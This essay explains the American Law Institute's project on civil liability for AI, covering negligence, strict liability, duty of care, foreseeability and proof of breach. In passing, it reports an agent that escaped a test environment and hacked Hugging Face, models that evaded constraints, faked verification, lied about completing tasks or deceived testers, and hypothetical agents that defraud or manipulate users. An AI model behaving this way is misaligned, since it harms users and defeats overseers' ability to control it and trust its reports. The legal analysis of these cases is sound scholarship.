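# Negligence and the duty of care for AI developers in the American Law Institute's liability project

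## The project and why it starts from negligence

The American Law Institute (ALI) is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that has published systematic accounts of American law for about a century. Its texts don't bind courts, but judges often follow them, especially in tort law, which governs when one person must compensate another for an injury. Since October 2024 the ALI has been drafting its Principles of the Law on civil liability for artificial intelligence, which address who should pay when an AI system hurts someone or damages property. The draft starts from negligence, under which a person or firm pays for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Many scholars who write about AI would prefer strict liability, under which the firm pays no matter how careful it was.

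Most of the ALI's work on torts consists of Restatements, which set out the common law (the law that judges make case by case) as it stands. Where courts have decided too little for a Restatement, the ALI writes Principles, which draw on existing doctrine to offer guidance for future cases. According to the American Law Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the main readers of Principles are legislatures, agencies and private bodies, along with courts when an area is so new that little law exists.

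Mark Geistfeld, a torts scholar at New York University, is the project's Reporter, the scholar who drafts the text. In May 2026 he explained on *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, an episode of the law firm podcast Consumer Finance Monitor, why the project is written as Principles rather than a Restatement. A Restatement of AI liability would have been "overly skeletal", he said, because there are too few cases. The Principles use the same format as a Restatement, with a short black-letter rule, comments and a Reporter's note, but their notes give reasoning where a Restatement would cite decisions. Geistfeld still bases the Principles on existing law rather than trying to invent better law. He thinks the ALI's members would fight over an invented text and courts would have no reason to defer to it, because the ALI's expertise lies in drawing sound conclusions from existing legal materials. The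 main material here is the Third Restatement of Torts, a nearly finished work of many volumes.

That method largely explains why the project starts from negligence. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale and is the project's Associate Reporter, observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The views in his article and in Geistfeld's articles are their own, and the ALI has not adopted them. The ALI posts news of the project on the ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page, which also carries summaries of several such articles, with a warning that posts do not necessarily represent the Institute's position.

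### How the project arose and where it stands

The idea for the project came out of a conference in Palo Alto in the autumn after ChatGPT's release. According to Geistfeld, two research organisations, Carnegie and the RAND Corporation, feared that AI companies were taking safety too lightly and assuming that no law would apply to them until Congress passed one. The organisers invited a few tort scholars to tell the industry that tort liability already applied and that careless firms would have to pay damages. People in the industry responded that they would welcome a more precise statement of what the law required of them. Geistfeld then wrote a proposal with some of them and Carnegie, and the ALI's Council approved it in October 2024.

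The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own page, lists staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, companies whose liability is at stake, as participants. It also lists federal and state judges, trial lawyers and professors, including Christiane Wendehorst of Vienna, whom Ramakrishnan counts among the scholars who want something stricter than negligence. Geistfeld says the project has about 60 advisers and calls the group highly representative. He argues that balance matters because a one-sided text would carry less weight outside the ALI.

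The project covers only physical harm, meaning bodily injury and property damage. When the American Law Institute (ALI) announced it, the first lawsuits over generative AI mostly concerned copyright and privacy. The project excludes those subjects and defamation because all three have their own doctrines and separate Restatement projects. The ALI left open whether to widen the scope later.

The draft is not public, so outsiders know its wording only from Geistfeld's spoken description. As he described it in May 2026, the first principle states that common-law principles of tort liability apply to AI models and systems, and it includes working definitions of both terms. The next requires reasonable care from anyone who "distributes, provides, or releases" a model or system. Later sections cover matters such as causation. This first portion focuses on commercial distribution and leaves the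 liability of users for a second round. Geistfeld was still revising the draft at the time, so the wording may have changed.

The American Law Institute's *Project Life Cycle* describes the drafts that an ALI text passes through. The Reporters first write a Preliminary Draft of part of the work for the advisers and a consultative group that any ALI member may join. After revision, the text goes to the Council as a Council Draft. The ALI does not release either draft to the public. If the Council agrees, the Reporters prepare a Tentative Draft for the members to debate and vote on at the Annual Meeting in May, and the ALI releases that draft to the public afterwards. Once the members approve it, the Tentative Draft states the ALI's position, and lawyers and judges may cite it as such until the official text appears.

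The AI project is still near the beginning of this path. The American Law Institute (ALI) scheduled a meeting of advisers for March 2025 in Philadelphia. It announced that the late-June meeting Geistfeld mentioned in his May interview would take place online on 26 June 2026, then scheduled another for 30 October 2026 in Philadelphia, on a Preliminary Draft. No public account of either 2026 discussion has appeared. Two meetings in four months is fast by the ALI's standards, since a consultative group normally reviews a Preliminary Draft no more than once a year. Even so, the *ALI Reporter* (2026), the institute's quarterly newsletter, listed the project as ongoing in July and recorded no vote on it at the May 2026 meeting. In early December, the drafts were still behind a sign-in page for members and participants. Under the usual procedure, the membership could approve any part of the text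 no earlier than the next Annual Meeting, in May 2027 in Houston.

Geistfeld expects the complete work to take "easily a decade", but he expects courts to cite preliminary drafts long before that. There is some precedent for early influence. The ALI finished drafting its Restatement on tort remedies only in May 2026, and by July the Supreme Court of Hawaii had adopted the Restatement's approach to punitive damages. But the ALI's members had approved large parts of that text at earlier meetings. A Preliminary Draft on AI lacks that approval, and a court that wanted to rely on one would first have to obtain a copy.

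### The elements of negligence

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and harm. Suppose a company releases a health assistant built on a language model, and a father asks it how much fever medicine to give his daughter. The assistant recommends ten times the safe dose, he follows its advice, and the girl suffers liver damage. Her family must show that the company owed people like her reasonable care (duty); that it failed to take that care, say by releasing the assistant without testing its answers about doses (breach); that proper testing would have prevented this overdose (causation); and that she suffered an injury of a kind the law compensates (harm). If the company tested as thoroughly as was reasonable and still missed the error, the claim fails at breach and the family bears the loss. Under strict liability, the company would pay whether or not its testing was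 reasonable.

Geistfeld expects causation to raise some of the project's hardest and most contentious questions, though the drafters had not yet examined it in depth in May 2026. AI models are probabilistic, and he compares the problem to lawsuits over drugs and toxic chemicals, where scientists can show that exposure raises a risk but not why one person fell ill and another did not. In the overdose example, suppose proper testing would have cut dangerous answers about doses from ten in a million to six. Carelessness then accounts for four in every ten overdoses, but no family can show that it more likely than not caused theirs, so every family loses under the ordinary standard of proof.

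If that happened in every case, Geistfeld argues, the duty would have no practical effect, and a right without a remedy is a problem under several state constitutions. He also rejects excusing plaintiffs from proving causation merely because it is hard to prove.

### Product or service

After a physical injury, the plaintiff will usually plead both negligence and products liability, the body of law on defective products, part of which imposes liability without fault. The court then has to decide whether the AI system is a product. If it is a service, like legal or financial advice, only the negligence claim remains.

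For decades, courts needed no theory of what counts as a product because products, unlike services, were things one could pick up. Geistfeld recalls that New York's highest court had no occasion to define "product" until a few years ago, long after it had begun deciding cases about products. The ALI did not settle the question either. Section 402A of the Second Restatement, from which strict products liability grew, ran to about fourteen pages by his estimate. By the 1990s the case law filled a volume of more than 300 pages, which still left the status of software to future courts because there were too few decisions to restate.

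Geistfeld argues that tangibility mattered because a manufactured object embodies its maker's safety decisions. A jury can examine a ladder and judge whether it is safe without hearing how anyone at the factory behaved. A lawyer's advice provides no such object, so the jury has to look at what the lawyer did. The test for an intangible thing is therefore whether one can judge it apart from its maker's conduct. A trained model seems a fair candidate, since people who didn't build it can run it and observe how it performs.

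Information is hard to classify as a product or a service. A ladder can have a defective design, but it is hard to say what the proper design of information would be, since truth is sometimes the standard and often not. Courts hearing claims against social media companies have provisionally treated the platform as a service when the complaint concerns the content of the information, and as a product when it concerns the method of delivery, which Geistfeld likens to the cover of a book. This distinction gives little help with AI, because everything a model puts out is information. A rule that information is always a service would classify all of that output without further inquiry, so the drafters need some account of which information belongs in which category. Geistfeld said the advisers received the first attempt "lukewarmly". He was more comfortable with the revised version he was about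 to send them, but he did not describe how it separates the two categories.

The leading AI decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit by the mother of a fourteen-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide after months of conversation with chatbots on the Character.AI app. A federal trial judge let the core claims go forward, in both negligence and products liability. The judge treated the app as a product only insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. This distinction is close to the one drawn in the social media cases and has the weakness that Geistfeld identifies.

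The prominent *Garcia* ruling does not resolve whether an AI model is a product or a service. It was a preliminary ruling by one federal trial court, and as Ramakrishnan records, the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle the case along with four related ones, so no appeal court will review it. By his count, no state court had clearly decided the same question for software when he published later that year. The spring 2026 verdicts in the social media addiction cases, which newspapers described as products liability, do not resolve the question for AI models either, because they concerned a different technology.

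Even if courts clearly ruled that models are products, negligence would still govern many cases. Products liability covers commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan points out that it would miss harm from a model that its developer uses only internally, from a model that thieves steal because the developer guarded it badly, and from many models that developers give away. He also worries that it focuses juries on the finished product and the interests of consumers, when in some cases they should ask how the developer behaved and what it owed to everyone else. He thinks extending products liability to models may be justified on balance, but finds the case for it "more uneasy" than the *Garcia* court supposed.

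### The dispute over strict liability

The usual argument for strict liability is that often nobody, including the developer, can fully explain why a model produced a given output, so injured people will struggle to show what the firm should have done differently. The other argument is that a firm that must pay for all the harm its systems cause will consider that harm when deciding how much to spend on safety and whether to release a system at all. Under negligence, injured people bear the losses that occur despite the firm's reasonable care.

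American law already imposes strict liability on a few activities, such as blasting. Under the Third Restatement, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Whether AI meets the second condition depends largely on how a court describes the activity, because millions of people use chatbots but only a handful of companies train the most powerful models.

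An incident in the summer of 2026 strengthened this argument. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible. Keith Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, used the incident to argue that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that no one can fully remove, and that it fits the old category of ultrahazardous activities. The argument is strong on that point, since negligence does not compensate people for harm that occurs despite all reasonable care. But the agent reportedly took little more than the answers to a test of hacking skill. That loss is hard to describe as bodily injury or property damage, so the incident may fall outside the ALI's project under any liability rule.

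The choice of rule also matters more if lawsuits are to replace new regulation. In October 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Ana-Maria Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House wanted lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, while experts doubted that existing law covered agents that go rogue. At the end of that month, Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has long argued for strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI, addressed the same gap in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026). He called for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

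Ramakrishnan's main objection to a general strict rule is that developers do not capture all the benefits of their models. As an invented example, suppose a function that finds flaws in software would earn its developer $10 million and bring $50 million in benefits to people who pay nothing for it, such as the customers of companies that fix their systems. Criminals would also use it to cause $20 million of damage despite every reasonable precaution. Releasing it would give society a net gain of $40 million. Under strict liability for the damage, the developer would lose $10 million by releasing the function, so it withholds it. Under negligence, a court can count the benefits to outsiders when it decides whether releasing the function was reasonable. The developer releases it and owes nothing if it took proper care.

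The victims of the criminals are then $20 million worse off, and they may fairly ask why they should bear this loss when the benefits go to others. Ramakrishnan largely sets that question aside. He accepts that justice between the two parties is central to tort law, but he finds legal doctrine and ordinary moral thought both divided over whether it favours fault or strict liability. He thinks it plausible that total harms and benefits matter more than justice between the parties when the risks are as large as a biological catastrophe. A reader who gives the victims' complaint more weight than he does will find the objection less persuasive.

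Weil instead replies that subsidies can reward the benefits while strict liability charges for the harms. In the example, a public payment of a little over $10 million would bring the function to market, and the victims would still receive compensation. Ramakrishnan answers that strict liability distorts developers' choices about whether and how to make particular powerful functions available. General support for AI companies would not correct those choices. The payment would have to be tied to the individual function, and a public body would have to estimate that function's value to outsiders. A court cannot order such a payment, so a judge who adopted strict liability would impose the charge without the subsidy meant to balance it. This makes Weil's pairing a better proposal for a legislature than for the common law.

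Geistfeld's own argument against a general rule of strict liability concerns the cost of insurance. He makes it in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, whose abstract the torts scholar Christopher Robinette has posted. Many accident victims already have their own insurance, especially health insurance. When a company's liability insurer pays for the same injury, two policies cover one loss, and the public pays for both through its own premiums and the price of the company's products. Strict liability would greatly increase this double coverage by making companies pay for many more injuries. Geistfeld grants that strict liability might make AI safer than negligence does, given the problems of proof, but he argues that potential victims benefit only if the added safety is worth more to them than the increase in what they pay for insurance.

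The strength of the argument depends on quantities that nobody has yet measured for AI. It is weakest for people without their own insurance, who have no policy for a second one to duplicate, and for disasters too large for ordinary policies to cover. It is also a much stronger objection to a rule that makes AI companies pay for everything than to a narrow one.

Geistfeld told the Consumer Finance Monitor podcast that people overstate the black-box problem, because courts can often judge a system's behaviour without looking inside it. But he suspects that the law will need "targeted rules of strict liability" for cases where a system's opacity does prevent a claimant from proving their case. He did not say which cases those would be.

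## Duty of care and foreseeable harm

In a negligence case, the judge decides whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. Under section 7(a) of the Third Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care to the people at risk. This rule covers a developer whose model might generate advice to take a fatal overdose, even if the victim had no contract with the developer. Courts presume that the duty exists, but may exempt a whole class of cases for reasons of policy.

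For purely financial loss, by contrast, the law presumes no duty of care. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report for a client, and a lender who had no dealings with them lost money by relying on it. New York's highest court, in an opinion by Benjamin Cardozo, refused to let the lender recover for the accountants' negligence. People still owe each other no duty of care against purely financial loss unless a contract, an invitation to rely or some other special relationship connects them. Wages lost because of a broken leg don't count as purely financial loss, since they follow from a physical injury.

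The duty to avoid causing emotional harm is also narrow. Courts allow claims by people put in physical danger by someone else's carelessness, by some who see a close relative killed, and by families when an undertaker mishandles a relative's body. They seldom allow claims much beyond these. In 2011 a New Jersey appeals court held that a restaurant owed no such duty to vegetarians distressed to learn it had served them meat.

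Ramakrishnan tests these rules on an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer carelessly let it malfunction. The customer has no negligence claim against the developer, who is in the same position as the accountants in *Ultramares*. He compares the agent to a parrot that escapes from a famous stock trader and starts uttering market tips. People who lose money by following the parrot can't sue the trader, and existing doctrine does not distinguish the parrot from the fraudulent agent. But if the sales agent encouraged a psychotic man's delusions about his brother until he attacked the brother, the developer would owe the brother ordinary reasonable care. The duty differs because the customer's injury is financial and the brother's is physical, even if the developer was equally careless in both cases.

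Ramakrishnan calls such gaps remedial black holes. He finds others where a chatbot draws a child into sexualised conversation and causes severe distress, and where a shop's automated security system locks in an innocent customer.

### A duty borrowed from crimes and intentional torts

Ramakrishnan thinks courts would make liability far too broad if they closed these gaps with a general duty not to cause distress or financial loss. Users who had grown attached to a model, as many did to OpenAI's GPT-4o, could sue the company for retiring it. Even a narrower duty not to enable fraud would expose a programming teacher to lawsuits whenever a former student cheated people online.

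He proposes a narrower duty, under which developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable human took them. This would still be a negligence rule, so a developer who took reasonable care would not be liable.

One of Ramakrishnan's grounds is that leading developers have publicly promised governments to guard against such behaviour. The law sometimes holds people to statements on which others have relied, a doctrine called estoppel. It doesn't quite fit here, because the victim of a fraudulent agent has probably never heard of the promise. Ramakrishnan answers that governments obtained the promises partly to protect such victims, and may have held back from regulating because of them. This is his weakest ground. The 2023 White House commitments he cites dealt with testing for misuse, societal risks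 and threats to national security, which is quite different from promising that a sales agent won't cheat customers. A court also couldn't use them to bind a developer that never signed them.

He has a better argument, which is that the victim depends on the developer. Courts have been more willing to protect people from financial loss when those people depend heavily on someone else's care, and a customer who reasonably believes what an agent says cannot check how well the developer tested it. The developer also made the agent, including any tendency it has to deceive.

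Ramakrishnan relies on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee who defrauded an outsider. The dissent objected that the loss was purely financial. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour, that he was likely to commit fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that developers have a similar warning because advanced models have already deceived people in tests.

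The comparison is limited because *Moore* depended on one man's record, and a general awareness that some bankers steal would probably not have been enough. The case therefore most strongly supports a claim against a developer whose own tests showed that the model in question was deceptive, or would have shown it if the developer had tested properly.

The proposed duty could still grow too broad. The law of fraud is narrow largely because the victim must prove the fraudster's state of mind, so a court would have to decide when a model's false statement is a fraud and when it is a mistake. Ramakrishnan thinks an agent that pursues goals can have intentions in the relevant sense. That covers an agent that lies to close a sale, but it is less clear how to treat one that simply invents a refund policy. He also discusses extending the duty to agents that leak private facts, make contract offers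 by mistake, or repeatedly enter a database and cost its owner money without damaging anything. Courts have long resisted such duties because they fear liability with no clear limit. That concern is stronger here than in *Ultramares* because one flawed model can mislead millions of people.

Most of these harms are not physical, so they fall outside the ALI's project for now. But if a chatbot's manipulation leads to a suicide or an assault, the injury is physical and the ordinary duty applies.

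### Where foreseeability enters

Even when the harm is physical, the developer may argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Cecil Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026) shows that American courts consider foreseeability at three points in a negligence case. In many states, the judge considers it when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty. The jury considers it under breach, because the care a reasonable person takes depends on how likely and how serious an injury looks beforehand. The jury considers it again under scope of liability, traditionally called proximate cause, when comparing the actual injury with the risks that made the conduct careless.

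The torts scholar Jonathan Cardi illustrates breach with two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Although the damages differ in size, the two are equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

Judges have disagreed for a century about whether foreseeability should help decide if a duty exists. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard caused a package of fireworks to fall, and the explosion injured a woman standing some distance away. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because no one could have foreseen danger to her. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that people owe care to everyone and that a jury should consider foreseeability as part of proximate cause. Under Cardozo's approach, a judge can end the case before a jury hears it.

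The Third Restatement removes foreseeability from the duty question, and courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have done the same, but most states have not. According to Abungu, courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless strong reasons of policy or principle defeat it, while New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case. A lawsuit over the same AI accident might therefore reach a jury in Iowa but end before trial in New York. The ALI's Principles draw mainly on the Third Restatement, but Geistfeld did not say in his May interview whether they adopt this part of it.

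### How generally to describe the harm

Whether a harm is foreseeable depends on how generally the court describes it. A developer can easily foresee that a health assistant will sometimes recommend a dangerous dose, but not that it will give a particular wrong figure to a particular father. Plaintiffs will prefer the general description and defendants the specific one.

Geistfeld favours defining foreseeable harm more generally. He told Consumer Finance Monitor that a developer need only foresee general patterns in how its system will perform, and that its safety obligations follow from those categories of risk. A company that trains a diagnostic model only on white men can foresee that the model will be worse at detecting tumours in everyone else. A chatbot developer can foresee that someone will ask how to build a bioweapon, so the chatbot needs a filter. These categories are at the right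 level of generality because each is specific enough to suggest a precaution, even though the developers can't know which patient will suffer or who will ask about weapons.

The harder cases involve emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed and which may appear only as a model becomes more capable or meets new situations. Geistfeld accepts that developers will be unable to foresee some of it, and notes that the same is true of humans. Unforeseeability will become a weaker defence as evidence accumulates. Ramakrishnan cites a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which developers acknowledged that models had evaded constraints, faked verification and lied to users about completing tasks. A developer that knows of such reports can hardly call a model's false claim of success unforeseeable, even if it can't predict when its own model will make one.

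Abungu would relax the test further for agents that carry out long tasks with little or no supervision. Abungu rejects the familiar argument that nobody is at fault when such systems are opaque and independent, because engineers chose both qualities. They use enormous neural networks because these outperform simpler programs whose reasoning people can follow. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the model find its own way to obtain it. Abungu calls these decisions abstraction choices, because the engineers leave the model's inner reasoning out of the problem they set out to solve. On this view, a company that gave up predictability for performance should not escape liability by saying that it could not predict the result.

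Courts that still examine foreseeability under duty should therefore, in Abungu's view, accept a broad category in advance. It would include any personal injury that results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of the defendant's agent. (A misaligned agent pursues aims that its makers did not intend.)

Abungu's main example is a hospital that uses an AI agent to schedule treatment and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer would argue that the error came from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. If the judge agreed that no reasonable developer could have anticipated this, the judge could end the case before trial.

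In a state like Iowa, the judge would presume a duty. The developer might respond that AI is too valuable to hospitals for courts to impose open-ended obligations on the companies that make it. Abungu would reject that argument except in extraordinary circumstances, such as when national security was at stake.

Under Abungu's own rule, the judge would ask only whether the patient suffered a personal injury through misuse, misalignment or malfunction. The patient did, so the family would not have to show at this stage that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error. The family could still lose, because a jury would then decide whether the developer had designed, tested and deployed the agent carefully, and whether the death was a foreseeable result of any carelessness.

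A description this broad makes nearly every injury foreseeable at the duty stage, since misuse, misalignment and malfunction cover almost any way an agent could hurt someone. This causes little trouble if the jury uses a narrower description later. A jury cannot work out what a developer should have done just from knowing that its agent might injure someone. The more specific risk that a scheduling agent might rank an urgent patient too low suggests testing the agent on emergencies or having a doctor approve its changes. The developer could have foreseen that risk without foreseeing the interaction that caused the error.

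The narrower description also limits the scope of liability. Suppose the developer never tested how the agent handled emergencies, and the agent sends a patient's appointment time to her violent former husband, who attacks her at the hospital. The attack is a personal injury from a malfunction, so it falls within Abungu's category. But it is unrelated to the risk that made the failure to test careless. To win, the patient would have to show that the developer was careless about protecting her information.

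The torts scholars Gregory Keating and Dilan Esper object that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries won't make anyone more careful, since nobody can guard against what they can't anticipate. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter under breach and proximate cause. This answer is enough to meet the objection. Abungu also argues that a broader duty might push developers towards more transparent designs, but that depends on whether a transparent design is available.

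A hospital might well schedule operations with a program that follows explicit rules, and a jury could find it careless to sell an opaque agent for that job. But no simple, readable program can do everything a general-purpose agent does, and Abungu accepts that agents work because of the same engineering choices that make them unpredictable. The developer's choice was therefore whether to build a general-purpose agent at all, and a jury can judge that choice only by weighing the agent's benefits and the burden of precautions when it decides breach. Abungu's conclusion about duty doesn't depend on the argument from engineering choices. The Third Restatement leads to much the same result because it leaves foreseeability to the jury in every kind of case.

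### Criminal misuse by third parties

A harm can be foreseeable and still fall outside the duty of care. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal its contents. Any developer could foresee that a few students would turn to crime. Ramakrishnan still finds it highly implausible that the developer should be liable simply because it released the model. The theft causes a financial loss, but the same question would arise if the student disabled hospital equipment and patients died.

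The Third Restatement takes a similar view of ordinary sales. Comment h to section 19 notes that shops that sell cars and guns can foresee that some buyers will misuse them. It adds that it would be troubling if juries had to decide every claim that a shop failed to screen its customers, so a judge should first consider whether public policy supports a duty. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check that their customers have valid licences. The coding tutor is in much the same position, because it can't easily tell a future thief from anyone else who wants to learn programming.

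Both kinds of misuse are foreseeable, but the request for help with a bioweapon is different because the danger is clear from the request itself, and a filter can block it with little effect on other users. In such a case, the criminal's responsibility does not excuse the developer. Under section 449 of the Second Restatement, a defendant whose conduct was negligent because it created a risk of crime can't escape liability on the ground that someone else committed the crime.

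Some cases fall between these two. Ramakrishnan describes a user who shows strong signs of distress, obtains information about suicide from a model and uses it. The developer had failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected the signs. He thinks courts might set a demanding standard for such claims but should not rule them out.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2024 that liability should attach only to applications that meet particular customers' needs, not to the base models underneath. This view has some merit, because a foundation model has so many possible uses that its developer can't examine them all. Ramakrishnan accepts that this makes misuse hard to foresee and insure against, and that courts may need to limit the duty of care. But he calls complete immunity indefensible.

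Ng's rule works best when the danger comes from how another firm has modified or applied the model. It is a poor fit for the bioweapon request, because the base model may contain the dangerous knowledge regardless of which application is used. The duty in the ALI's draft covers models as well as systems, so base models have no general exemption.

The courts have yet to say how far a developer's duty extends to violence by its users. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that a wrongful death suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in a man's killing of his mother and himself did not have to wait for related state litigation, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In the California state courts, an order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) halted further pleading challenges in several suits against OpenAI. A defendant would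 normally use such a challenge to argue that it owed no duty.

That month, another California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Temporary emergency orders like this one do not decide whether a company owes damages. The 2025 *Garcia* ruling remains more informative about duty. The negligence claim in that case survived a motion to dismiss. It could do so only if the plaintiff had adequately alleged a duty, so the judge must have thought that the boy's mother had.

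### Models used inside the firm and stolen models

A model can cause harm before its developer releases it, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026 when it escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. The duty in the ALI's draft applies when a developer distributes, provides or releases a model. Read literally, it doesn't cover a developer that runs a model only for its own staff, or one whose poor security lets a thief copy the model. It probably does cover a developer that gives a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking the tester's security, because that counts as providing the model.

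Ramakrishnan argues that the general duty in section 7(a) covers all of these cases, because running a dangerous model or storing it carelessly creates a risk of physical harm even if no one releases it. For theft, he cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the Florida Supreme Court held that an organisation that kept anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Courts are most willing to recognise such a duty when the stolen thing is dangerous and the harm is severe and highly foreseeable. A model that can help design a pathogen fits that description much better than an ordinary chatbot stolen to send spam.

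The draft may already cover a developer's internal use of its own model. Its opening principle, that ordinary tort law applies to AI, would keep the duty in section 7(a) in force alongside the specific duty on release. But a developer that runs its own model is also a user, so the drafters may not address internal use in detail until their second round of work, which deals with users.

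## Reasonable care, industry custom and proof of breach

Once a court accepts that a developer owed a duty of care, the injured person must prove that the developer breached it. Lawyers often explain reasonable care with a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Someone aboard could have reported the leak in time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that omitting a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss. He found the barge's owner partly to blame because it was fair to expect a man aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbor.

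Suppose an AI developer could add a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks on water systems. The filter would cost $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $500 million disaster from 1% to 0.4%. That reduction is worth $3 million a year, so omitting the filter would be careless under the test. If the filter also blocked useful answers worth $1.5 million a year to engineers, the burden would rise to $3.5 million a year, and omitting the filter would be reasonable.

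The developer can find the $2 million in its budget, and engineers can roughly estimate the damage from a failed water system. But nobody can yet measure the two probabilities or the value of the blocked answers well. Testers can count the dangerous requests a filter stops, but not how many would have led to an attack. A small error in the probabilities can change the conclusion. If the filter cut the yearly chance to 0.2% instead of 0.4%, it would prevent $4 million of expected harm, and omitting it would be careless even after counting the lost answers.

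Juries rarely do this arithmetic. California's standard instruction tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The test is more useful for showing lawyers what to argue about, including the harm that excessive caution can do. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. A model that refuses too often withholds information that most people need, but one that answers everything will help some people harm themselves. Under negligence, the developer is liable only if its choice between these risks was unjustified.

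Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that much of this resembles familiar products liability work. Every model architecture trades off risk against function, as every car frame design does. He compares monitoring to human conduct, where someone in a position to notice and control a danger must take reasonable care to do so. Whether a firm is in that position depends on its place in the supply chain.

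### Whether releasing the model was careless

The weighing test is harder to apply when no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Gabriel Weil argues in a July 2026 manuscript that a negligence claim then fails, because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

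Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead said they took reasonable precautions. He thinks the first defence would invite punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish outrageous conduct. California has also barred defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

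This answers Weil's claim that negligence law cannot cover the decision to release a model. But a jury would have to weigh all of the model's benefits against all of its risks, which is much harder than judging one filter. The Third Restatement also allows judges to find no duty when a plaintiff claims that merely making a product was negligent. The argument is therefore most likely to succeed where the developer had clear warning of a serious danger and released the model anyway.

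### Industry custom

Because the costs and risks are hard to estimate, lawyers will often point to what other developers do. The leading case on custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's decisions. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Their crews had no working radios, so they missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these owners responsible. Radios were cheap, and Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

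Section 13 of the Third Restatement follows this approach. Following custom is some evidence that a firm was careful, and departing from it is some evidence that the firm was careless, but a jury may reject either inference. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that in practice courts generally treat a failure to meet safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) concludes that voluntary standards for AI can therefore carry legal weight. Its main example is the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency.

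Industry custom is most informative when many firms have tried different precautions for years and learned from accidents. Because so few companies train the most powerful AI models, competition may lead all of them to skip the same test. Their practices also change from month to month, so a precaution that was normal for one model may be inadequate for the next. Following rivals' practices is therefore weak evidence that a developer took reasonable care.

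A rival's precautions can be good evidence against a developer that lacks them. Ramakrishnan notes that several developers now monitor conversations for signs of serious distress. A company that doesn't would struggle to convince a jury that monitoring is impractical, even if too few companies do it to establish a custom.

Custom has much more force in medical malpractice. A doctor generally meets the standard of care by doing what competent doctors customarily do, and a jury usually may not find the customary treatment itself careless. Ramakrishnan credits the legal scholars Bryan Choi and Chinmayi Sharma with suggesting a similar professional standard for AI developers. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes requiring engineers to hold a licence before building commercial AI products. They would have to complete standard training and follow technical and ethical rules written by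 the profession, and they could lose their livelihood if they fell below a minimum standard of care.

Her main illustration is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, some in under four weeks. Hospitals used tools that later studies found unfit for patients because of basic errors in training or testing. Under her proposal, such errors would be malpractice. Because they broke well-known rules of method, the example supports a professional standard where experts already agree on what counts as competent work.

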